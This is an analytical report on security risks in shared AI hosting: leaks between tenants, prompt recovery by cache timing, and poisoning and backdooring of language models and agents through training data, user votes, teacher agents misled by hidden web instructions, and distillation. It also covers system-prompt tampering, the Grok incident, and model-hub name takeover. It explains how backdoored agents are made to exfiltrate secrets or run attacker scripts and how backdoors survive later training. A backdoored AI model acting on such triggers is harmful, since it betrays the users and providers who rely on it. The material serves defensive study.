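The 2026 intruders came in through datasets, but hosted apps also hold many secrets, because they often need keys to other services and their developers store those keys on the platform. In mid-2024 Hugging Face said it suspected that someone had accessed some of the secrets in Spaces without authorisation. Dataconomy's *huggingface was hacked* (2024) reported that the company revoked tokens and notified the affected members.

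In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and the Chinese platform ModelScope, with about 97 per cent of the apps on Hugging Face. They looked for well-known mistakes in isolating apps from one another, such as open internal networks and exposed Kubernetes credentials, and found none on any of the three platforms. This result is encouraging after Wiz's findings, but it doesn't cover systems such as the dataset processing through which the 2026 intruders entered.

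Separation between the users of a single app was much weaker. On all three platforms, requests from different users could run in the same container and write to the same log, and the platforms did not delete temporary files between sessions. If an app passes user input unsafely to the operating system, a hostile user can run commands through it, leave a program behind and collect what later users type. Such a flaw can harm both kinds of platform client, the developer who built the app and the people who use it.

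The researchers' scanning tool produced large numbers, but some of them shrink on inspection.

| Problem | What the scan found | How firm the number is |
|---|---|---|
| User input that may run as a command | 1,442 places in the code | 83 of 300 checked by hand were real |
| Developers' secrets written to the log | 936 apps | 94 of 500 checked by hand were real |
| Passwords or keys left in code or container images | 4,846 apps | Comes from an existing scanner, with no new accuracy test |
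| Old versions of Gradio, a toolkit for building app pages, with known flaws | 139,475 apps | A count of versions; some of these apps may not be exploitable |
| Code that appears to give an outsider secret access | 27 apps | Some confirmed, others only suspicious |

If the samples are representative, the scan found about 400 real command flaws and 175 apps that actually leaked secrets through their logs. Those are small shares of nearly a million apps, though the tool also missed some cases.

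The leaked logs show how a platform's decision can expose a developer's mistake to the public. Hugging Face showed the button for viewing an app's log only to the developer, but any user of the site could obtain the log of any public app through another route. A developer who followed the official advice to store keys in the platform's settings could therefore expose a key by printing it once while debugging. Hugging Face masked its own access tokens in the logs, but not keys for other services.

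Users' text leaked the same way. Gu and colleagues identified 9,372 apps that write user input to their logs, including 5,755 that log prompts for language models and 62 that log personal medical information. They used a language model to classify the inputs by the names and labels in each app's code, so the figures count apps by the information they request and don't measure how many patients entered any.

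A key exposed in a log can also extend the harm to another provider. About 138 apps logged credentials that users had entered, such as their OpenAI keys. Separately, an official Replicate app contained an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account. Most hosted apps spread improvements through copying, which also spreads mistakes. The same Hugging Face token was in the container images of 76 other apps.

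Gu and colleagues count 32,678 public copies of AutoTrain, Hugging Face's own training app, all with a default setting that writes access tokens to the log. (They also give 23,533 as the number of copied apps on all of Hugging Face, so they must have counted copies in two different ways.) The number of copies is a poor measure of how many developers an attacker could have harmed. The tokens are most dangerous when a developer has switched on Dev Mode, which allows remote editing of a running app, and of 1,807 public apps in that mode, 15 leaked a token.

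Isolation can also fail between an old client and a new one. Hugging Face allowed newcomers to register the names of deleted accounts, while access tokens from the earlier account stayed valid for up to 24 hours. An attacker who had briefly held a company's name could therefore use an old token to access a private app that the company later created under that name. The attacker would also have to guess the app's name, which the researchers argue is feasible using names on GitHub, a code-sharing site. But among organisations with the same account name on both sites, only about 5 per cent of the apps exactly matched the name of one of the organisation's GitHub projects. The attack looks practical against a few clients with predictable app names, but much less so against clients in general.

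The researchers reported their findings to the platforms and received $2,369 in rewards from Hugging Face. They recommend that platforms keep logs private, mask every secret and restrict the reuse of names, none of which would require separate machines for each client.

### Reading a prompt from the speed of the answer

An attacker may be able to learn what another client asked without running any code on the platform. The leak comes from prefix caching. Many services keep the KV cache of intermediate results for a while after finishing an answer. If a later prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the server can skip the work for that part and return the first token sooner.

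If the server shares its stored prefixes among all clients, an attacker can recover part of the insurer's prompt by timing responses. The attacker sends a prompt that begins with a guess at the insurer's text and measures the time to the first token. A fast response suggests that someone recently sent the same beginning. The attacker then tries different continuations, keeps the one that gets the fastest response, and extends the guess token by token.

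*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of earlier attacks of this kind. PromptPeek recovered users' inputs with an average success rate of 99 per cent, the templates around them with 98 per cent, and whole prompts with 95 per cent. It needed 148 to 306 requests per token. EarlyBird succeeded 89 per cent of the time at about 113 requests per token. InputSnatch's success rate ranged from 43 to 100 per cent across 13 areas of law.

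At PromptPeek's rates, recovering a 20-token passage, perhaps a name and a diagnosis, would take about 3,000 to 6,000 requests. The attacker has to send them before the server discards the cached text. Chu and colleagues list cache lifetimes of five minutes at Anthropic, five to ten minutes at OpenAI, one hour by default for Google's Gemini, and hours to days at DeepSeek. To finish in five minutes, the attacker would need to send 10 to 20 requests a second, which a rate limit might prevent, although correct guesses could keep the text in the cache longer.

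The attacker also needs the insurer's standing instructions, because the application puts them ahead of each claim and prefix caching works only if everything from the first token onwards matches. An outsider has to recover these instructions before he can get to the claim, but a former employee or a client of the same software vendor might already have them. The attacker's requests must also go to a server that holds the victim's text, which is harder to arrange in a large fleet than on one test machine.

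The attack fails if the provider reuses each client's cached text only for that client. A provider can therefore use prefix caching without being vulnerable to this attack.

#### What a separate cache costs

Giving each client a separate cache makes the server repeat work whenever two clients send prompts that begin with the same text. In tests by Chu and colleagues, separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9 per cent for Llama-2-13B, an openly available model with 13 billion weights, and by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent for the 70-billion-weight version.

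Giving each client a separate cache prevents reuse between clients, and how much this matters depends heavily on what they send. In one collection of multi-turn conversations, 31 per cent of the cached material could be reused within a single user's requests and only 9 per cent between users, so separate caches would keep most of the benefit. In a collection of prompts for many different tasks, none could be reused within a single user's requests and 63 per cent could be reused between users, so separate caches would lose all of the benefit.

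Delaying cached answers to make them look uncached is a worse remedy. Response times vary considerably even without a cached prefix, and an attacker can repeat measurements until a small average difference shows. To hide that difference, the provider would have to delay most cached answers so much that the cache would be of little benefit.

The researchers' own system, SafeKV, shares only text that seems harmless. New text is private at first. Pattern-matching rules check it for details such as telephone numbers, a small language model screens it for less obvious personal information, and a larger model checks doubtful cases. SafeKV makes text that passes available to all clients, but makes it private again if the pattern of requests resembles an attack. Compared with full separation, SafeKV cut the delay before the first token by up to 41 per cent and handled up to 2.66 times as much traffic.

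Those are best cases, and the protection now depends on how accurately the system identifies sensitive content. It may classify a planned takeover as harmless if the description contains no names or numbers. For a hospital or a law firm, a separate cache seems worth the somewhat slower answers because it avoids relying on that classification.

### Influence between requests in one batch

Requests that a server groups into a batch share the model's weights, but the calculations for one request normally don't use another's data. Other clients' text should therefore not affect the insurer's answer, apart from tiny rounding differences. Researchers have studied how this separation can fail accidentally, because of a design meant to improve efficiency, and how it can be deliberately sabotaged.

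Hayes, Shumailov and Yona examined accidental failures of isolation in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some implementations give every expert a fixed number of places per batch. Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to another expert. An attacker whose tokens fill an expert's places can therefore change how the model processes another client's tokens in the same batch, and possibly that client's answer. Conversely, if the victim's text determines whether the attacker's tokens get a place, the answers the attacker receives carry some information about that text.

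This attack works only if the model limits how many tokens each expert accepts across the whole batch, the attacker's request lands in the same batch as the victim's, and the attacker's tokens take places that the victim's would otherwise have had. This would be hard to arrange for a chosen victim in a large fleet with constantly changing batches. The provider can remove the problem by giving every expert enough room for all the tokens in the batch, or by applying the limit to each request separately. Either change can use more memory or leave some computing power idle, which the limit was meant to avoid.

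Küchler and colleagues studied architectural backdoors, which an attacker could use to break isolation between clients deliberately. These backdoors are in the list of operations that a model performs, rather than in its weights, where backdoors are ordinarily placed. An attacker could add a step that copies data from one request in a batch into the answer to another whenever a trigger appears. Further training would not necessarily remove the backdoor, because it is not in the weights.

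The attacker needs a provider to run his altered design for other people. If he uploads it as a private model that only he uses, the batch contains nobody else's text to steal. A popular model on a hub would suit him better if other companies served it to their clients. A provider can defend itself by refusing outside designs and running the weights only with its own code, but it can then support fewer models. It can also check every operation for data flowing between requests, but a strict check would also reject some legitimate methods of compressing a model's calculations that use values from the whole batch. Processing every request alone would stop both kinds of influence, but the provider would lose the efficiency it gains from grouping requests.

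## Poisoning a model that many clients share

An attacker has to get past the barriers between tenants to read or change another client's data, but not to tamper with a shared model, because all the clients depend on the same weights. Poisoning means altering those weights, or the material a model learns from, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers often aim for a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears, because the provider and clients then have little reason to look for one.

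An attacker can also change what clients receive without modifying the model. They can alter the code that samples each token, or they can alter the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that an application places before every conversation. These are two of five places an attacker can tamper, along with training data, user feedback and stored weights.

| Point of tampering | Who could reach it | Clients affected | How to undo it |
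|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text the provider collects from the web; data suppliers; insiders | Every client, once the provider releases the model | Remove the poisoned text and retrain, or try to train the behaviour away |
| User feedback | Any user whose votes on answers go into training | Every client, after the next update | Return to the previous version and discard the votes |
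| Stored weights | Intruders or staff who can overwrite the files; the supplier of a base model | Every client served from the altered copy | Restore a verified copy; if the base model arrived tampered, replace it and repeat all later training |
| Sampling or serving code | The provider's engineers, an intruder, or the supplier of a software package | Every client whose requests pass through that code | Reinstall clean code |
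| System prompt | Staff or intruders with permission to edit it | Every user of the application, almost immediately | Restore the earlier text |

A backdoor harms only those clients whose input contains its trigger. None of the repairs recalls answers that clients have already acted on.

### How many documents it takes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker may be able to get documents into that collection. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

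*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 72 models trained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set of training data and repeated every combination three times.

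Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then a string of randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was intended to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is more improbable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough for the attack to work.

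The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, and their share of the training data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. An attacker who needed to poison a fixed share would have to write more text for a larger dataset.

| Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1 per cent share |
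|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million weights) | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion weights) | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.000004% | About 6 million |

The last row is an extrapolation well beyond the experiment. If the pattern holds there, poisoning gets easier with scale, because a provider that collects more text gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

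In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. There the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

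The paper's best-known result, though, concerns a mild backdoor, which makes the model write gibberish. Gibberish can deny a client an answer, but it can't mislead anyone, and the client will probably notice it. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They say they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns such a model into a product.

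### From gibberish to commands

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a user's computer, so a backdoor in an agent can do much more damage than one that only corrupts text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model.

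The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a legitimate request on the right company's machines. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, while others stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer.

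In the finished 4-billion-weight agent, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts after poisoning with prose, but on only 3.2 per cent after poisoning with imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose gives the model a belief about what a situation requires, which later training doesn't contradict, whereas imitation conversations teach a pattern of reply that is easier to overwrite. Whatever the reason, the result makes filtering harder, because the more effective documents also look more ordinary.

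These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is appropriate for an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, but it overstates the risk in any single conversation. The rare-string trigger succeeded on only 10.5 per cent of prompts even by this measure.

The paper's summary reports the 92 per cent result alongside the finding that the attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005 per cent. But the low-rate tests used the weaker rare-string trigger and only one training run per rate. The command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents and on 0.8 per cent with roughly 50,000, so chance must account for much of the difference.

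The 2,500 documents were short, totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught Souly's models to write gibberish. A similar amount of poison therefore had a far weaker effect when the aim was a specific command that had to survive further training. Hu and colleagues kept the size of the training text constant, so their experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text mattered. But it suggests that 250 documents are not always enough to create a backdoor.

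Within the range tested, larger models were more vulnerable. The file-path trigger succeeded on 13.1 per cent of prompts at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Commercial models are far larger, and it is unknown whether the trend continues at their size.

### Votes from a single user

Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad, and some providers use these votes in training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can poison a model through these votes, even without being able to write the answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then votes for the answer whenever the false statement comes up. Training on these votes makes the model more likely to give the false statement, even in conversations that don't involve a coin.

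The coin gives the model a roughly even chance of producing the rewarded answer. This helps because training changes a model little when it already gives that answer almost every time, and nobody can vote for an answer the model never gives.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, of which 200 were poisoned. Before the attack, the model chose the false claims about invented things, such as an animal called a wag, in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent when the attacker's prompts included the target question. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

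Answers to open questions were much harder to poison. When asked what a wag was, the model went back to its earlier answer, even with up to 2,000 of 5,000 votes poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 votes poisoned, it gave false answers 16 per cent of the time. The exception was insecure code. With only 200 poisoned votes, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60 per cent of its answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

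For one user to change a hosted model this way, several conditions must hold:

- The provider has to train on votes from ordinary users, with little filtering. Hundreds of prompts about coin flips from one account would be easy to spot.
- That user has to supply enough of the votes. In most of the tests the attacker supplied 10 per cent, which no individual could do on a service with millions of users.
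- The provider's training method has to respond as the tested one did. With a second common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the effect was only 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on open ones, although the paper calls the two comparable.

The second condition may not be much of an obstacle. When the false claims were financial news, adding 100 poisoned votes to 10,000 clean ones made the model choose the false headline 73 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent without poisoning. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share. But the researchers built their dataset to imitate a voting user's records and did not attack a live service, so the experiment shows a weakness in the training method but not whether any provider is exposed.

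### Agents trained on other people's data

Companies that build agents often fine-tune someone else's model on recordings of successful tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) examines three ways to plant a backdoor in such an agent. The attacker could supply poisoned recordings, supply a base model that already contained the backdoor, or tamper with the websites and tools that a stronger "teacher" agent used while making the recordings. Each backdoor was meant to make the finished agent send a user's confidential information to an outside server when it encountered the trigger.

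The researchers tested agents on simulated customer service for a shop and on browsing tasks. For customer service, 40 poisoned recordings among about 4,000 had no effect and 80 worked about 1 per cent of the time, but 100 worked 97 per cent of the time. For browsing, 225 was the smallest number with any effect, and 454 worked 99 per cent of the time. Agents with the backdoor completed their normal tasks about as well as clean ones, so a company that checked only performance would have found nothing wrong.

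Tampering with a website is the most novel of the three routes, because the attacker never touches the training data directly. The attacker hides instructions in a page, the teacher agent follows them, and the recording of its mistake is used to train the student. Hidden instructions can mislead even an unpoisoned agent, and before training they worked on the student 17 per cent of the time in customer service and 41 per cent in browsing. After training on the contaminated recordings, they worked 100 per cent of the time in customer service and 92 per cent in browsing.

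Screening the records helped little. The best of four screening models caught 69 per cent of the contaminated browsing records and raised no false alarms. It would still have missed about 380 of the 1,242, more than the 225 that produced an effect in the earlier test. On customer service records, none of the four caught more than 21 per cent.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that, because the AI supply chain is so concentrated, one compromised base model could carry a backdoor into thousands of deployments. Their experiments train one agent at a time and don't measure such spread. It would depend on companies building on other developers' models, which they already do. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, which Cursor built by further training Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. A backdoor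 in a base model of that kind would reach users of Cursor's programming tool only if it survived the additional training.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Further training usually happens in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good examples. Preference training, such as DPO, teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The table shows what clean versions of these stages did to backdoors planted earlier. The percentages come from different tests, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

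| Experiment | Clean training after the backdoor | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, backdoored base models | Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples | Above 90% in customer service and 100% in browsing afterwards |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100% at first, then 20%, then 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion weights | The same | 100% at first, then 7%, then 8% |
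| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file-path trigger | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages |

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in programming agents that made them upload a file of passwords and keys when they came across a certain comment in code. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely reduced what was left. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for completing clean tasks in which the trigger never appears, so it never penalises the hidden behaviour. Similarly, when Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a backdoored agent only for completing tasks, its performance improved by about ten percentage points and the backdoor still worked more than 99 per cent of the time.

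To explain why some backdoors outlast fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues consider a single small training step. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the malicious action. Let *g*<sub>b</sub> and *g*<sub>c</sub> be the gradients of the backdoor's loss and of the clean training loss, meaning the directions in which changes to the weights would increase each loss fastest. After a clean step of size η,

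*L*(after) ≈ *L*(before) − η (*g*<sub>b</sub> · *g*<sub>c</sub>).

A backdoor therefore survives better if its loss starts low and if clean training doesn't pull the weights against it, which would make the product *g*<sub>b</sub> · *g*<sub>c</sub> negative. An attacker can prepare for both by refining the backdoored model before handing it over. When the researchers did this with the 7-billion-weight model, the backdoor worked 74 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 20 per cent for the unrefined version. The attacker needed to know what kind of work the model would do but didn't need to know the developer's data.

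In these tests, the larger model solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of programming tasks before the tampering and only 6.7 per cent afterwards. A developer who had seen the original's scores would probably have rejected the tampered version.

Other evidence suggests that clean training can disable a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when 2 per cent of the data was poisoned. After clean DPO, the model's answers scored about the same with and without the trigger, and the paper concludes that the backdoor was inactive. But DPO had almost no effect in Hu's experiment, possibly because the preference data concerned safe conversation, which has little to do with running commands. Souly and colleagues also found that their language-switching backdoor slowly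 faded as pretraining continued on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

Hu and colleagues cite Souly's study as showing that such backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but Souly and colleagues list that as an open question and describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Based on the results so far, a provider can't rely on ordinary later training to remove a backdoor, though an attacker who hasn't prepared for that training can't assume the backdoor will survive it.

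### What a distilled model inherits

Providers often make a cheaper model by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher". If backdoors pass from teacher to student, poisoning the teacher could also affect clients who use only the student.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) report in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that most earlier backdoors don't pass from a teacher model to a student distilled from it. A rare trigger seldom appears in the text used for distillation, so the student isn't trained on the teacher's response to it. The researchers got around this by building a trigger from several words that are each common in such text. The teacher's malicious behavior appears in full only when the words occur together, but the individual words carry enough signal for the student to acquire the backdoor.

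Whether a backdoor passes to the student also depends on what the student trains on. It can train on the teacher's written answers alone, or also on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain much more information. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that backdoors causing a model to refuse requests pass only weakly through written answers and substantially more through the probabilities. An outsider who copies a hosted model through its API often gets only the text, while the provider has both.

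In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student model gets its backdoor from its teacher. They trained teacher models from three families to refuse any request containing the string "tq", then distilled each one using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. When the string always came at the end of a prompt, students refused 95 to 97 per cent of prompts containing it. When its position varied, the Qwen student refused 16 per cent, the Llama student 47 per cent and the Gemma student 79 per cent.

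The researchers then trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, supplying the refusals for the 150 triggered prompts themselves. When the trigger string came at the end of a prompt, the Llama and Gemma students still refused 87 to 93 per cent of the time. They had learned the backdoor from those 150 examples alone, and only the Qwen student, the smallest, needed the teacher. In ordinary distillation, however, the teacher writes the answers, and a clean teacher would presumably answer the triggered prompts normally, leaving the student no refusals to copy. An attacker with a rare trigger like this one would therefore have to contaminate both the teacher and some of the prompts used for distillation, and contaminating the prompts would require a separate break-in at every company that distils the model.

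A distilled model's backdoor can also respond to strings other than the exact trigger. The Qwen teachers trained with the string at the end refused 99 per cent of prompts that ended in some other odd pair of letters, so they had learned to react to almost any strange ending. Their students refused 44 per cent of such prompts. This kind of backdoor is easier to find by accident than one that responds only to its exact trigger.

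### Changing the draw without changing the model

Tampering with the sampling code leaves the model's weights unchanged, so even a perfect inspection of them would not reveal it. The financial experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which altered code nearly doubled the frequency of favourable words, also tested watermarking, a safeguard that regulators have begun to rely on. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that the sampling code adds to a text, typically by favouring words from a list that changes according to a secret rule. Software with access to the rule can later confirm where the text came from.

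A crude version of the attack raised the frequency of favourable words in credit assessments from 1.2 to 3.2 per cent, but it destroyed the watermark. A subtler version that accounted for the watermark's secret rule had a smaller effect but left the watermark slightly stronger than before. An intact watermark can therefore show which provider's system produced a text, but not whether anyone interfered with that system.

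Yao and colleagues conclude that switching between suppliers cannot protect a client, because all such models sample tokens in much the same way. Their evidence is thin. They tested three models of about 7 billion weights with three prompts each, and the comparison lacks a baseline rate for each untampered model. Even if the method works on every model, the attacker still has to get into each provider's serving software, unless several providers install the same compromised package.

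The proposed defence combines a hardware source of random numbers based on quantum physics with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code. Together they brought the rate of favoured words back to about its natural level. The quantum source alone achieved a reduction of only about 35 per cent, because the attacker's code could still run. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from controlling which code runs, which a provider could do without quantum hardware. The defence also appears to have removed the watermark, since the watermark score fell from 28.5 to about −1 in the same test.

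### The change to Grok's system prompt

A case from May 2025 shows how quickly an edit to a system prompt can spread. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the Grok bot's prompt on X without authorisation and against company policy. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review, which suggests that the edit came from inside the company.

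The edit required no poisoned data, no training and no access to the weights. It took effect for the whole bot at once, and restoring the prompt undid it. It didn't reach everyone who uses Grok, because xAI's account concerns the bot on X, and developers who use a model through an API normally write their own system prompts. Even on X, not every answer went wrong. The change was easy to notice because it put a conspicuous subject into public replies where it didn't belong. An instruction to recommend one supplier slightly more often, or to leave a certain weakness in code, would have been much harder to notice.

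*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on individual ChatGPT accounts that resembles editing a system prompt. ChatGPT lets each user save custom instructions that it adds to every conversation. In the experiment, an attacker with a stolen password changed these instructions so that ChatGPT wrote insecure code. As of June 2025, ChatGPT did not notify users when their instructions changed, even if the change came from another continent. Seven of eight participants, all with experience in programming and security, missed the planted weaknesses. Each stolen password exposes only one account, but the same instructions in an operator's system prompt would reach all of that operator's users.

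### Why a lack of known cases is weak evidence

In every case described here except the Grok edit, researchers tampered with their own models. That is reassuring only to the extent that someone would be likely to notice a successful attack.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt out of 100 million, a tester who tries a million ordinary prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it at least once, and might then dismiss the odd answer as a common language model mistake. Tests of quality can't expose a backdoor like the one in Hu's poisoned agents, which never issued the malicious command on a standard set of clean tasks and matched unpoisoned models in general ability.

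Searching for the trigger directly is possible in principle. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor, and Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the most successful method in their programme. But it needs a great deal of computation, and a large language model has too many possible text inputs to search. It also requires access to the model's weights, whereas clients of a model API can only send prompts and read the answers.

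Finding a trigger would not prove that someone had deliberately poisoned the model. Models sometimes learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these just like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these exploitable shortcuts natural trojans. To confirm malicious poisoning, an investigator would have to trace the behaviour to particular data or to an intrusion and show that somebody intended it. Few people outside the provider could do that.

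The lack of known cases is evidence against frequent or crude attacks, since the Grok edit showed that users soon notice when a model behaves strangely in public. It may also mean that attackers have had easier options, such as stealing keys. It is very weak evidence against a patient attacker who has a rare trigger but has not yet used it.

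## Tampering with model hubs and gateways

An attacker who cannot poison a model may still be able to tamper with the hub or gateway through which clients get it. A hospital that downloads a model depends on the hub to send the right file under the right name, and an insurer that sends requests through a gateway depends on the gateway's code to pass them on unaltered. Most of the evidence on hubs comes from researchers who tested what an attacker could do. The evidence on gateways also includes real attacks, in which intruders published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway twice in 2026.

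### How opening a model file can run code

A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and Python carries them out in order as it opens the file. Most of them create data such as numbers and lists. Others make Python find a function by name and call it, which is necessary for rebuilding complicated objects. An attacker can use these instructions to call a function that runs commands on the computer.

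The commands run before the hospital's engineer has a working model to test. A scanner can search the instructions for dangerous function names without carrying them out, but attackers can disguise the names. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites earlier work in which disguised files got past current scanners. A loading program can also refuse to call any function outside a short approved list, which is safer than scanning but stops some legitimate files from loading.

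Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced for storing weights, contains no executable instructions. The file starts with a header that lists the name, shape, data type and position of each block of weights, and the rest is the weights themselves. Loading the file could therefore run code only if the program reading it had a flaw.

The safetensors format protects the hospital's server from malicious code in the weights file, but the model can still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights. The format also doesn't prove who made the file. Some models come with their own Python code, which a loading library will run if the developer turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Nguyen and colleagues found projects that turned it on for models that a security scanner had flagged. Platforms also have to open datasets, and intruders used one to break into Hugging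 Face in July 2026.

### How an attacker takes over a deleted name

Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's name (Author/ModelName), and many programs fetch models by this identifier alone. Hugging Face also lets anyone register the name of a deleted account, so a stranger can take over that name and upload a replacement for a public model under the same identifier.

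Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this attack Model Namespace Reuse. It has four steps:

1. A developer publishes a model, and other people write its identifier into their programs and catalogues.
2. The developer deletes the account, perhaps after another company buys the business.
3. An attacker registers the old account name and uploads a tampered model under the old identifier.
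4. The next program that asks for the identifier receives the attacker's model.

If the model disappeared along with the account, downloads fail for a while and clients have a reason to investigate. But if the developer first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old identifier to the new one, and downloads keep working. The redirect ends when an attacker registers the old name, because an existing model under that name takes priority over it. Clients then get a different model without an outage or a change to their code.

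Unit 42 tested this attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both have catalogues of models that clients can run on the provider's machines, and many of those models come from Hugging Face. In each catalogue, the researchers found several models whose authors no longer had accounts. They registered one of the vacant account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers, and deployed it from the catalogue. On Vertex AI, the code ran in a dedicated container with limited access to other systems. On Azure, it gained the permissions of the service running the model, which gave the researchers initial access to the user's Azure environment.

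A hospital that picked such a model from a cloud catalogue might never have dealt with Hugging Face. Google's catalogue showed a green tick beside models like these, but the tick meant only that Google had checked they could be deployed.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. A daily scan could still miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of its deletion, because the account would appear to exist again. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models under vacant names. The researchers deployed the tampered models themselves, so their tests show that the takeover works but not that it has harmed anyone.

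Clients can protect themselves with little effort by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model instead of the latest. On Hugging Face, each version has a commit identifier, a long string computed from its contents. An attacker who takes over a model's name can't practically produce a different model with the same identifier, so a pinned program stops with an error instead of loading the attacker's version. Clients could also keep their own checked copy, but with either method someone has to decide when to take updates.

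### How far flagged models spread

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to find out whether anyone uses suspicious models. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database by January 2026, and looked for the models' names elsewhere.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
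| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Further training by other developers | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Apps on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

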